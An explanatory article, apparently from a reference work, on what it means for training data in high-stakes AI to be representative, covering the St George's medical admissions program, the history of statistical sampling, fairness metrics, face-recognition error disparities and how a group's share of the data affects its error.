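# Representativeness of Training Data in High-Stakes AI and the Choice of a Reference Population

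## What is a training dataset a sample of?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. When the examples are records of people and the model helps decide who gets a job or a loan, it matters whose records they are. Developers and regulators usually ask whether the data are "representative". The word has several competing meanings, but Chasalow and Levy (2021) argue in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that they share the idea of one thing standing for another, such as a sample for a population.

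The question is most pressing for high-stakes systems, those whose output affects a person's health, liberty, livelihood or access to essential services. High-stakes uses are health care (who receives a test or a treatment), hiring, credit, policing (where officers patrol, whom they stop) and public services such as welfare benefits. One of the earliest documented failures occurred in selection for professional training, which belongs with hiring because it determines who may enter a livelihood.

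### The St George's admissions program

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over the first screening of applications. At this stage, assessors rejected about three quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70 per cent of those who reached an interview received an offer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his fellow assessors read the forms and wrote rules to mimic them. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

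Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in the British Medical Journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, report that he modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Inputs like these, which indicate a protected attribute without stating it, are called proxy features.

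Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the program at work in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the operator to enter a candidate as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19, and then to change only the sex and race, which raised the score to 37. Higher scores were worse, and the operator explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. The 18-point difference fits the penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for women, although IEEE Spectrum describes them as points subtracted from a score and Collier's figures imply that they were added.

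Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body with power to investigate breaches of the Race Relations Act. According to Lowry and Macpherson, the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, and as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. On their figures, 60 people are 3 per cent of the applicants but equal to 12 per cent of the roughly 500 interviews on offer. Other sources differ on the details. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, describes the 60 as non-Caucasian candidates in a single year, and IEEE Spectrum gives the number of applicants as 2,500.

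The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. It recommended that staff who use a selection program find out what it contains, that no one person have sole charge of any stage, and that the national form ask about racial origin. In Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), a minister said that the school had accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had earlier rejected.

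Staff had missed or dismissed the problem for years. A senior committee reviewed the program before its formal adoption and, Collier writes, saw nothing wrong. When a later internal review noticed the weights on name and birthplace, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only marginal effects. The rules did come from that data, but their effects were more than marginal. Lowry and Macpherson also stress that the program passed on existing prejudice and added none of its own.

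Nobody had falsified the records, and the program reproduced the panel's judgements closely. The school had in effect chosen the panel's habits as what the records should represent. It could instead have chosen the applicants' real ability to become doctors, the make-up of the applicant pool, the make-up of the country whose patients the graduates would treat, or the choices that a panel without prejudice would have made. Each option calls for a different dataset, and no one can choose between them by statistics alone.

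### Features, labels and three sets of records

Franglen wrote his rules by hand. A developer today would give the same job to a learning algorithm, but the ingredients would be much the same. Each past applicant supplies a set of features, the facts the model may use (exam grades, surname, place of birth), and a label, the recorded outcome it has to predict (the panel's grading). Write the features of applicant *i* as *xᵢ*, the label as *yᵢ* and the model's prediction as *f*(*xᵢ*). Training means adjusting the internal numbers of *f* to make the average error over all *n* records as small as possible:

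(1/*n*) × Σ loss(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

The loss is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Each record carries the same weight unless the developer decides otherwise, so a group with many records influences the result more than a group with few. The formula measures correctness only against the label, *y*. If the label is a panel's grading, the model learns to predict gradings, even if its developers believe it has learned to predict merit.

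A model with enough internal numbers can nearly memorise its training records, in which case its error on them is a poor guide to how well it will do on anyone else. Developers therefore split their records into three sets. With 10,000 records, they might use 7,000 as a training set to fit the model, 1,500 as a validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, and 1,500 as a test set. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the model will perform on new people. If they improve the model after seeing the test result, the test set has become a second validation set and the estimate becomes too favourable.

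In 1979 St George's ran something like a test, in which the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants. The editorial's wording suggests that Franglen kept modifying the program until the two agreed. If so, the 90 to 95 per cent agreement is closer to a validation result than a test result. If the figure means agreement on decisions, it is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected every applicant would have agreed with the panel about three quarters of the time.

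Even a cleaner split would have left a more basic limit, because the assessors who had supplied the pattern also supplied the answers to the test. Records that a developer sets aside at random from a dataset come from the same people, places and procedures as the rest of it. Testing on them can reveal memorisation, but not a fault that runs through the whole collection. Finding such a fault requires comparing the collection with something outside it.

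### Who could enter the data, and who did

The natural comparison for a training dataset is the target population, the people on whom the system will be used. Two narrower groups lie between this population and the dataset: the people who could have been included, given where and how the data were collected, and the people who were. Survey statisticians call a list of the first group a sampling frame.

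For St George's, the target population was everyone who would apply in the years after the program came into use. The data could only have come from people who applied to the same school in earlier years, a fairly close match that became less close over time. Women's share of enrolments across higher education was rising in the 1980s, according to the minister's answer in Hansard, while the program kept applying a pattern from the 1970s. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and it can develop even if the dataset was a good match when it was collected.

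The gap would have been much wider if the school had tried to predict success as a doctor instead of the panel's approval. It had only 150 places a year, so it could follow careers at the school for only the 150 or so applicants who took them up, and not for the other 1,850. Lenders are in the same position, because they learn whether a borrower repays only after making the loan. A hospital has test results only for patients whom a doctor sent for the test. In each case, an earlier decision determined who can appear in the data with a label.

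Such gaps are common because developers often use data that others collected for another purpose. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, point to historical records that organisations kept for purposes such as control, and to material scraped from the internet. They use the term "selective forces" for whatever makes some people more likely than others to end up in a sample, such as non-response to a survey. A researcher who can observe such a force can often correct for it, in the design of the sample or afterwards, so the serious risk comes from forces that nobody has noticed.

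Survey statisticians address this problem by controlling the chance of selection. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Arthur Bowley, who in 1910 called it the "first essential" of sampling that every member of the group have nearly the same chance of inclusion. Later theory allowed the chances to differ as long as the researcher knows them. If researchers interview one in 100 members of a small group and one in 1,000 of everyone else, they can count each answer from the small group as 100 people and each of the others as 1,000, so that the weighted total describes the whole population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a model of suicide attempts among American adults that used data from such a survey. The survey deliberately included extra Black, Hispanic and young adult respondents, and researchers then weighted the responses to restore the proportions of the civilian population.

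Random selection also gives grounds for trusting the sample on characteristics that nobody can check, a point Chasalow and Levy quote from the statistician Margaret Hogg. Most training data for high-stakes systems offer no such grounds. No one knows the probability that a given city resident would have appeared in a particular hospital's files, so the correct weights are unknown too. A developer can still compare the files with a census on age or sex and reweight them to fit, but agreement on age and sex is weak evidence that the files also match on income, or on how ill people were before they came in.

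It is easier to show that a dataset is unrepresentative than that it is representative, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard remark about a 2011 study of Twitter. The study compared American Twitter users with the national population on geography, gender and race or ethnicity. The mismatch was enough to reject the sample, but even if the users had matched the population on all three, they could still have differed on other characteristics.

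More effort cannot produce a sample that matches its population on everything. Chasalow and Levy call the hope for such a sample the "universal representativeness ideal" and explain that it fails because nobody can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for combinations of variables. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, six age bands and ten regions make 600 combinations, so a dataset of 2,000 people has on average just over three people in each. Anyone who calls a dataset representative has therefore chosen some characteristics to match and left out the rest.

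### Selection rates, errors and scores

Analysts compare a few simple quantities to see whether a model treats groups differently. The table shows invented applicants from two groups. A model gives each applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, which is meant to be the probability that the applicant is suitable, and the school interviews everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
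| Score 0.8 (interview) | 50, of whom 40 suitable | 20, of whom 16 suitable |
| Score 0.2 (rejection) | 50, of whom 10 suitable | 80, of whom 16 suitable |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 32 = 50% |
| Suitable among those scoring 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Suitable among those scoring 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects. The true positive rate is the share of suitable people whom the model selects, and the true positive rate gap is the difference in this rate between groups, which is 30 percentage points in the example. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the model selects, which is 10 of 50 in group A and 4 of 68 in group B. A model's scores are calibrated for a group if about 80 per cent of the group's members scored at 0.8 are suitable, and likewise for every other score.

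The invented model is perfectly calibrated for both groups and equally accurate, with 80 correct decisions out of 100 in each. Yet a suitable applicant has a four-in-five chance of an interview in group A and a one-in-two chance in group B. To close that gap with the same scores, the school would have to interview about 48 of group B's 80 low scorers, chosen at random, and about 38 of them would be unsuitable. The alternative is a model that better distinguishes suitable from unsuitable applicants in group B, which may require more data about them, or different data.

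All these measures except the selection rate require knowing which applicants were actually suitable. At St George's, the only available judgment of suitability was the panel's grading. The program could have scored well against that grading for men and women, and for applicants with European and non-European names, because it found most of the people the panel would have chosen. The selection rate does not depend on the panel's opinion, but it requires a count of applicants from each group, and in 1988 no such count existed for race. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them on the form.

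Without the count, people looked at the student body and were reassured by it. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that this was possible despite the biased program because many non-Caucasian candidates whom the school had passed over got the necessary exam grades and entered through clearing, the late round that fills leftover places. Clearing accounted for 37 per cent of non-Caucasian entrants, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasian entrants.

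A gap in selection rates does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) allowed for this in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted.

Whether a training dataset over-represents or under-represents a group depends on the reference population, the population against which someone chooses to judge the data's make-up. British university admissions are an example. National monitoring of applicants by race began in 1990, and in the 1994 figures that Younge reports, Black and Asian people made up about 5 per cent of the British population, more than 11 per cent of home applicants and more than 9 per cent of those accepted. A model trained on those admissions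 would have learned from data in which the Black and Asian share was nearly twice that in the census but smaller than that among applicants. The census is a doubtful comparison for institutions that recruit mostly young people, since over half of the Black and Asian population was under 25 while the white population was ageing.

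## What do people mean when they call a dataset representative?

Anyone who checks admissions records against the census is treating a representative dataset as a small copy of a population. Statisticians have argued over that idea since the 1890s, and several of the meanings AI researchers now give the word "representative" come from that argument.

### From the miniature to the method

Nineteenth-century official statisticians mostly counted everyone, or described a single case in depth because they thought it typical. In 1895 Anders Nicolai Kiaer, the first director of Statistics Norway, proposed to the International Statistical Institute that statisticians instead survey a part of the population that formed an "approximate miniature" of the whole. Chasalow and Levy point out that he wanted the miniature to show variation and extreme values, which a study of a typical case leaves out.

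Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, describes two of Kiaer's surveys. For a study of income and property, Kiaer selected about 11,400 men from the 1891 census who were aged 17, 22, 27 and so on and whose names began with certain letters, a rule that left no room for anyone's preferences. For a study of living conditions, which covered about 80,000 adults, he used the census to decide how many people to interview in each rural county. His interviewers followed set routes and visited different types of houses, but otherwise chose whom to interview. This survey relied instead on its match with the census.

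Kiaer still had to justify conclusions about matters that the census did not cover. He compared the sample and the population to a small barrel and a large one, and argued that if their contents agree wherever both can be tested, one may infer the rest of the large barrel from the small one. His living-conditions survey agreed with the census only in part. In the towns the mix of occupations was close, but 60 per cent of the men surveyed were married, against 53 per cent in the census. After further surveys, Kiaer also admitted that he had seriously underestimated disability, which mattered because a parliamentary commission was using the survey to plan disability insurance. According to Kalton, large representative surveys then disappeared from Norway.

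In 1895, most of Kiaer's critics objected to any sampling at all. By the mid-1920s, statisticians widely accepted sampling but disagreed about how to do it. In random selection, units enter the sample by chance. In purposive selection, researchers pick units so that the sample's averages match known population averages, called controls. They rely on correlation between the controls and the characteristics they don't know to make the sample match on those too. Chasalow and Levy give a textbook example. To estimate the average length of people's right arms when only the left arms are on record, researchers can choose people whose left arms are close to the average. This works because the two lengths are highly correlated, but few social characteristics are correlated that closely.

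A commission of the International Statistical Institute endorsed both methods in 1926. That year the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose between them, because the government was about to destroy the individual sheets of the 1921 census and wanted to keep a sample for future research of any kind. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages matched the country's on seven characteristics, called controls. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) reports that the averages agreed well on the controls but often poorly on other characteristics. The distributions, meaning how many people had high, middling or low values, agreed even less well, including on the controls. Gini and Galvani began to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise sense.

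Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, replied that one could define a representative method of sampling instead. Let *X* be the unknown average in the population and *S* the sample that a researcher happens to draw. From *S* the researcher calculates a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, and states that

*L*(*S*) < *X* < *U*(*S*)

Neyman called a method representative if it allowed researchers to calculate limits that contain the true population value, with errors no more frequent than a rate they chose beforehand, say once in 100 samples, whatever the population is like. He called the range between the limits a confidence interval.

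Random sampling passes this test because the uncertainty comes from the draw, which the researcher controls. Purposive selection fails because its accuracy depends on assumptions about the population, such as a straight-line relation between the control and the characteristic of interest, that nobody can check without the large survey the sample was meant to replace. Neyman also objected to selecting a small number of large districts. He wrote that a gambler who stakes £100 on one even bet cannot predict the outcome, but one who makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of winning or losing no more than £15 or £20. For a survey of Polish workers, he recommended selecting small districts at random within each of 113 regional groups, or strata. There were more than 120,000 of these districts, with about 250 people in each.

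Under Neyman's definition, a representative method can still produce a misleading sample. If 10 per cent of a population belongs to a minority, about 6 in every 100 random samples of 100 people will contain five or fewer of its members. The statistician Frederick Stephan, quoted by Chasalow and Levy, wrote in 1939 that long-run accuracy offers "but little aid and comfort to the victim of a poor draw". A representative method can also produce a lopsided sample because Neyman let researchers draw from different strata at different rates. He advised using the same rate for every stratum when nobody knows what the sample will be used for, as in the Italian case.

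National statistical offices adopted Neyman's approach for most of their major surveys. Kalton lists what it strictly requires: a complete list of the population, a known chance of selection above zero for every member, an answer from everyone selected, and weights that correct for unequal chances. Even good surveys rarely meet all four requirements, and samples without known selection chances have become more common again as the cost of proper samples has risen and the internet has made very large samples of the other kind cheap. Loan files and hospital records do not meet the first two requirements. Few training datasets for high-stakes systems could therefore be representative in Neyman's sense, and people who call one representative usually mean something else.

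### Why no sample is a miniature in every respect

Most people probably still picture Kiaer's miniature. Even a short list of characteristics leaves few records for each combination, and a long one makes a perfect miniature logically impossible. Once there are so many characteristics that no two people in the population share the same combination, leaving out any one person removes a combination, so the only sample correct in every respect is the whole population.

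In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", which Chasalow and Levy retell, a group sets out to assemble a congress that represents all of humanity. Its members cannot decide whether one delegate represents cattlemen, Uruguayans, men with red beards or people sitting in armchairs, and they eventually recognise that the congress is the world itself.

Balancing a dataset on even two attributes at once can be difficult in practice. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that researchers who tried in 2020 to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could do so for only one attribute at a time. Balancing race and gender together would have left too few pictures in some categories.

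Chasalow and Levy distinguish two reasons to match a dataset to a population on a given characteristic. The characteristic may correlate with what people want to learn from the data, or it may be socially or politically important. For example, a developer of a diabetes model has a statistical reason to match body weight, and may have a political reason to match ethnicity even if ethnicity does not improve the prediction.

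### Six meanings and their AI examples

In four papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected the ways writers used the phrase "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard take six meanings from the 1979 papers, while *Statistics and language*, an online textbook chapter, counts nine across all four. The examples below come from Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's reading of recent AI work.

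People often call a dataset representative as praise, without supporting the claim. A 2021 paper describes its dataset of questions about time as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" because the dataset was sampled from large Wikipedia passages. Researchers long treated ImageNet as representative without anyone having to call it that, assuming that a model that did well on its photographs would do well on other images. Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that this did not follow.

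A second meaning of "representative" is that no selective force has distorted the sample, and a third is that the sample is a miniature of the population. A dataset of volunteers at Tufts University illustrates both. Its makers reported that the volunteers broadly reflected the university's students in age, race and gender, which is a claim to be a miniature. They also warned that they had recruited people who were easy to reach on campus, so the data leaned towards people of student age and towards white and Asian people. These statements are consistent because the dataset resembles the student body, while a selective force makes it differ from the general public.

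"Representative" can also mean typical. For another dataset, researchers picked the top ten first names for each combination of race and gender, mainly by frequency, and left out unisex names. Such names are easy to recognise, but testing a hiring model on them alone would reveal little about how it treats applicants with rarer names. Neyman had a similar worry about a survey in Bulgaria, whose organisers favoured villages that resembled their region as a whole. A sample of typical villages understates how much villages differ from one another.

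Coverage means that the sample includes the variety of the population, whatever the proportions. The makers of a speech dataset, for example, tried to include as many languages as they could from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings. That aim did not require speakers of each language to appear in proportion to their numbers in the world.

Finally, a writer may use "representative" as a placeholder and then name the sampling method, as Kruskal and Mosteller recommended. For example, in their own experiments, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided Californian census records into 54 groups by age band, sex and race, then drew at random from each group in proportion to its size. From this description, a reader can work out what the sample should match and what it might miss.

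They add two categories of their own to these six. The first is synthetic data that imitate a real population or deliberately depart from it. The makers of one set of invented biographies, for instance, balanced gender and nationality more evenly than in the real biographies they started from. The second is silence, where the makers of a dataset do not say what it represents or what its limits are. Later users can come to treat such a dataset as representative simply because others have used it.

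### Reflection, coverage and representatives

Because several of these meanings overlap, and unsupported praise cannot be measured, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce them to three measurable concepts. A sample is a reflection if it has the same distribution as the target population. It has coverage if it includes the population's variety. It consists of representatives if single records stand for whole groups, as when an analyst replaces a cluster of similar patients with the one nearest its centre. Samples meant to avoid selective forces, and synthetic data, can fall under reflection or coverage, depending on their purpose.

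For high-stakes systems, the main conflict is between reflection and coverage. Suppose a population of 10,000 has 9,000 people in group A, 900 in group B and 100 in group C, and a developer can afford 300 records. Reflection requires 270 records from A, 27 from B and 3 from C, while strict coverage requires 100 from each group. Three records are too few to learn much about group C, but in the equal sample, without reweighting, group C would appear to be a third of the population.

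Weighting can correct only one of these faults. If each record from A counts as 90 people, each from B as 9 and each from C as 1, the equal sample describes the whole population correctly on average, though less precisely than the proportional sample would. But weighting the proportional sample's three records from group C cannot supply the information that a hundred would contain. A developer who knows the group sizes and has drawn at random within each group can therefore weight a coverage sample to reflect the population, but cannot do the reverse.

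Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also counted how often researchers use these ideas. They read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a special track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and 32 from ICCV 2021, a leading computer vision conference. One paper can appear in several rows of the table.

| Meaning in use | NeurIPS 2021 (108 papers) | ICCV 2021 (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
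| Sampling method named | 108 (100%) | 30 (94%) |
| Coverage | 66 (61%) | 27 (84%) |
| Selective forces, absent or present | 41 (38%) | 7 (22%) |
| Synthetic imitation | 18 (17%) | 5 (16%) |
| Miniature | 15 (14%) | 10 (31%) |
| Typical or ideal case | 14 (13%) | 4 (13%) |
| Unsupported praise | 10 (9%) | 2 (6%) |
| None | 2 (2%) | 1 (3%) |

Papers at both conferences used "representative" to mean coverage far more often than to mean a miniature of the population, so a reader who takes the word to mean "in the right proportions" will often misread an AI paper. This may be partly because the NeurIPS organisers recommended a documentation template that asks whether a sample is representative and gives "geographic coverage" as its example. The template probably had less influence at ICCV, where coverage was even more common, so it is probably not the whole explanation. The figures for selective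 forces need careful reading, because most of those papers mentioned such forces to admit that their data were not representative.

Many of the datasets in this count hold images, text or physical measurements, so the figures may not carry over to credit or hiring data. Naming a method is nearly universal in the count, but it does not establish that a dataset is representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard want dataset makers to also state which concept of representativeness they are aiming for, since nobody can judge a sampling procedure without knowing its aim.

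### Authority from statistics and from politics

The word "representative" was used in politics before it was used in statistics. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin treated representativeness as a matter of likeness, meaning that a person can stand for others by being sufficiently like them. This is the reasoning behind juries drawn at random from the community. In politics, a person can also stand for others on other grounds, such as expertise or an election, and these can conflict with likeness.

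Chasalow and Levy show the conflict in the history of American farm statistics. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on local crops, and the new Department of Agriculture soon took over the system. These reporters were valuable because they were unlike their neighbours. When their figures proved unreliable in the 1920s, the department began asking farmers to report only on their own farms, so it began to matter whether those farmers resembled the rest. Eventually the department turned to random sampling. Its data became more inclusive, but farmers lost the continuing role that the volunteers had had in producing the data. Having their records in a training dataset similarly gives people no say over what a developer does with the model.

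The pollster George Gallup drew on both the scientific and the democratic associations of the word "representative". In 1936 the *Literary Digest* magazine mailed ten million questionnaires about the presidential election. Kalton recounts that the two million replies gave Alf Landon 57 per cent, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61 per cent. Both the mailing lists and the replies overrepresented upper-class people. In 2017 Lohr and Brick reweighted the replies by how people said they had voted in 1932. The reweighted poll correctly predicted Roosevelt's win but still greatly underestimated his share of the vote.

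Gallup presented his own, much smaller polls as the scientific answer to this failure and as a way to restore the "voice of the common man". Chasalow and Levy note that he spoke of random sampling while his interviewers were filling quotas by finding set numbers of people of each type. Citing the historian Sarah Igo, they add that his early polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and poorer people, partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' picture of a likely voter.

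People's picture of a population can shape what they count as representative before they collect any data. For *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Robert and Helen Lynd sought a town "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", yet chose one with few immigrants and left its Black residents out of the results. One table shows how many schoolchildren agreed that the white race was the best on earth, but leaves out Black pupils' answers. Readers across the country nevertheless took the book as a portrait of America.

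Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" inspires trust that may not be warranted, because it sounds like both a technical finding and a promise of inclusion. When a company calls its hiring data representative, an applicant may take this to mean that people like her were treated fairly, when the company has checked only that men and women appear in the right proportions.

### Studies that do without representative samples

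Some scientists consider representativeness the wrong goal. In 2013 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and colleagues argued that studies of causes should avoid it. Chasalow and Levy quote the view that representativeness suits opinion polls and public-health applications but "is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study".

Researchers study fruit flies to learn about inheritance in other animals because they have reason to think the mechanism is shared, although nobody regards fruit flies as a sample of the animal kingdom. Similarly, a study of whether a chemical damages the lungs can compare exposed and unexposed workers who are otherwise alike. If the chemical acts the same way on everyone, those workers don't need to resemble the nation. Even Neyman allowed an exception of this kind. He wrote that a researcher who wants to learn how one quantity changes with another does better to pick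 people with widely differing values than to draw them at random.

Other epidemiologists replied by defending descriptive work, which establishes how common a disease is and who gets it. Much of the disagreement was about what epidemiology is for, but it also involved the factual question of whether an effect is the same in everyone. Where an effect varies with age or ancestry, a study of one narrow group gives the wrong answer for others, and researchers cannot detect the error from that study alone. Genetic research faces this problem because it has relied largely on people of European ancestry.

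Prediction systems are mostly like opinion polls. A model that predicts missed loan payments uses any pattern that lowers its error, whether or not the pattern is causal. One such pattern might be a link between postcode and default that holds in one city and not in the next. The model's accuracy is also an average over the people in the test set. If it is right for 95 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, its accuracy is 92.5 per cent in a test set with nine members of A for every member of B, and 82.5 per cent in one where the groups are equal in size. The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. The statistician David Hand, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, thought this assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

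Neyman's exception is still useful here because fitting a model resembles learning how one quantity changes with another. Developers may have good reason to choose varied training records over proportional ones. But if they want to state how often the system will be right, the test records must reflect the target population or be weighted to do so.

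## How does the share of each group in the data change a model's errors?

A model trained on a sample that exactly matches its population can still work badly for a small group. The sample may contain too few of the group's members to learn from, a problem that a larger sample eases. But if the model can apply only one rule to two groups that need different ones, that rule will usually fit the majority even with a larger sample, because training minimises the average error.

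Suppose the values of a blood marker are spread evenly from 0 to 20 in each of two groups. In group A everyone above 10 is ill, and in group B everyone above 7 is ill. The model has to use a single cutoff. If 90 per cent of the records come from group A, the cutoff with the fewest errors is 10, which is right for all of group A but wrong for the 15 per cent of group B whose values lie between 7 and 10. The error rate across all records is only 1.5 per cent. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would give the same cutoff, while raising group B's share above half would move the cutoff to 7, so the errors would fall on group A instead. The model can be accurate for both groups only if it can use a separate cutoff for each, and then it needs enough records from group B to find that group's cutoff.

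### *Gender Shades* and face recognition since

The best-known case of a good average hiding high error rates for one group involves software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined two collections of photographs that researchers used as benchmarks, or shared tests, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other. They then tested three commercial systems on a new collection they had built, balanced by gender and skin type. The systems' error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7 per cent, and did not exceed 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A system with such errors could still have a good average on a benchmark with few darker-skinned women.

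Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products, so they could not measure how much of the gap came from the training data. The companies' response offers some indirect evidence. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) note in *Representation Matters* that companies collected extra data to reduce the errors the study had exposed, and that this often raised overall accuracy as well.

Face recognition is a related task in which software checks whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software regularly. In 2019 NIST reported that the rate of false positives, where the software matches two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of one person, often varied by a factor of less than three.

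NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results up to March 2025, explains the two kinds of error differently. False negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting raises the false negative rate for dark-skinned people, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height raises it for very tall or very short people. More varied training data may do little about either problem. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than to pairs from another. NIST says that under-representation in the training images can cause this. The effect is similar to that of the single cutoff for the blood marker. NIST sets one threshold per algorithm, at which 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a match overall, and pairs from a group with generally higher scores cross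 it more often.

These differences persisted in NIST's September 2026 results, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the systems make more errors for groups including Black people, women, East Asians and older people. It counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people, but attributes them partly to how people use the systems, for example by searching with a grainy photograph. For software that estimates a person's age from a face, however, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms in May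 2026.

### An equation for a group's error

To separate the effect of a group's share from everything else that differs between commercial systems, researchers need a model of how error depends on the data. Rolf and colleagues propose one. If group *g* supplies *n_g* of the *n* training records, its error is approximately

error of group *g* ≈ *σ_g*² / *n_g*^*p* + *τ_g*² / *n*^*q* + *δ_g*

Only the group's own records reduce the first term, while records from any group reduce the second. The last term, *δ_g*, remains however much data the developer collects. The constants *σ_g*² and *τ_g*² set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents *p* and *q* set how fast those terms shrink. The equation applies only once each group has some minimum number of records.

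Suppose an extra year of experience adds the same amount to pay in two groups, but starting pay differs. The error in estimating the value of a year's experience belongs in the second term, because records from both groups help to estimate it. Each group's starting pay can be estimated only from that group's own records, so the error in estimating it belongs in the first term. If the groups do not differ in any way that matters for the prediction, *σ_g* is zero and their shares make no difference. *τ_g* is zero if the developer trains a separate model for each group, because one group's records then have no effect on another group's model.

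### Dividing the records between two groups

Suppose two groups make up 90 and 10 per cent of a population, *σ*² is the same for both, and *p* is 1/2, so that the first term falls with the square root of a group's sample size. A developer can afford *n* records and takes a share *a* of them from the smaller group. The second term and the floor do not depend on *a*, so the developer can ignore them when choosing it. Apart from a constant multiplier, the rest of the population's average error is

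*F*(*a*) = 0.1/√*a* + 0.9/√(1 − *a*)

At the minimum the slope of *F* is zero:

−0.05/*a*^(3/2) + 0.45/(1 − *a*)^(3/2) = 0

Rearranging gives ((1 − *a*)/*a*)^(3/2) = 9, so (1 − *a*)/*a* = 9^(2/3) ≈ 4.33 and *a* ≈ 1/5.33 ≈ 0.188. A developer whose only aim is a low average error should therefore take about 19 per cent of the records from the smaller group, nearly twice its share of the population.

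Each additional record lowers a group's error by less than the one before. In a proportional sample, the smaller group has a ninth as many records as the larger group. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, one more record from the smaller group lowers its error 27 times as much as one more record from the larger group lowers that group's error. The smaller group has a ninth as many people, so its extra record lowers the average error across the whole population three times as much.

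Rolf and colleagues give the general formula. If *γ_g* is a group's share of the population, its best share of the data is

*a_g* = (*γ_g* *σ_g*²)^(1/(*p*+1)) / Σ (*γ_g* *σ_g*²)^(1/(*p*+1))

where the sum in the denominator runs over all groups.

A developer might instead want to minimize the error of the worse-served group. The quantities to compare are then 1/√*a* for the smaller group and 1/√(1 − *a*) for the larger one, without population weights. Taking more records from the smaller group lowers the first and raises the second, so the higher of the two is minimized when they are equal, at *a* = 1/2.

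The table applies the three divisions to 10,000 records, with *σ*² set to 1 and the second term and the floor left out.

| Smaller group's share of the data | Smaller group's error | Larger group's error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional) | 3.16% | 1.05% | 1.26% |
| 18.8% (lowest average) | 2.31% | 1.11% | 1.23% |
| 50% (lowest error for the worse-served group) | 1.41% | 1.41% | 1.41% |

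Raising the smaller group's share of the data from 10 to 18.8 per cent reduces that group's error by more than a quarter but the average error by only about 3 per cent, so a developer who watches only the average would hardly notice the change. Raising the share further to 50 per cent increases the average error by 15 per cent from its minimum, and a developer has to decide whether equal errors are worth that increase.

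The figures of 19 and 50 per cent depend on the two groups having the same constants. If *σ*² is twice as large for the smaller group, perhaps because its members vary more, the average error is lowest when about 27 per cent of the data comes from that group, and the two groups' errors are equal when 80 per cent does. A higher floor for the smaller group would raise the 80 per cent figure further, and if the floor is high enough, no division of the data makes the errors equal.

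### Testing the equation on real data

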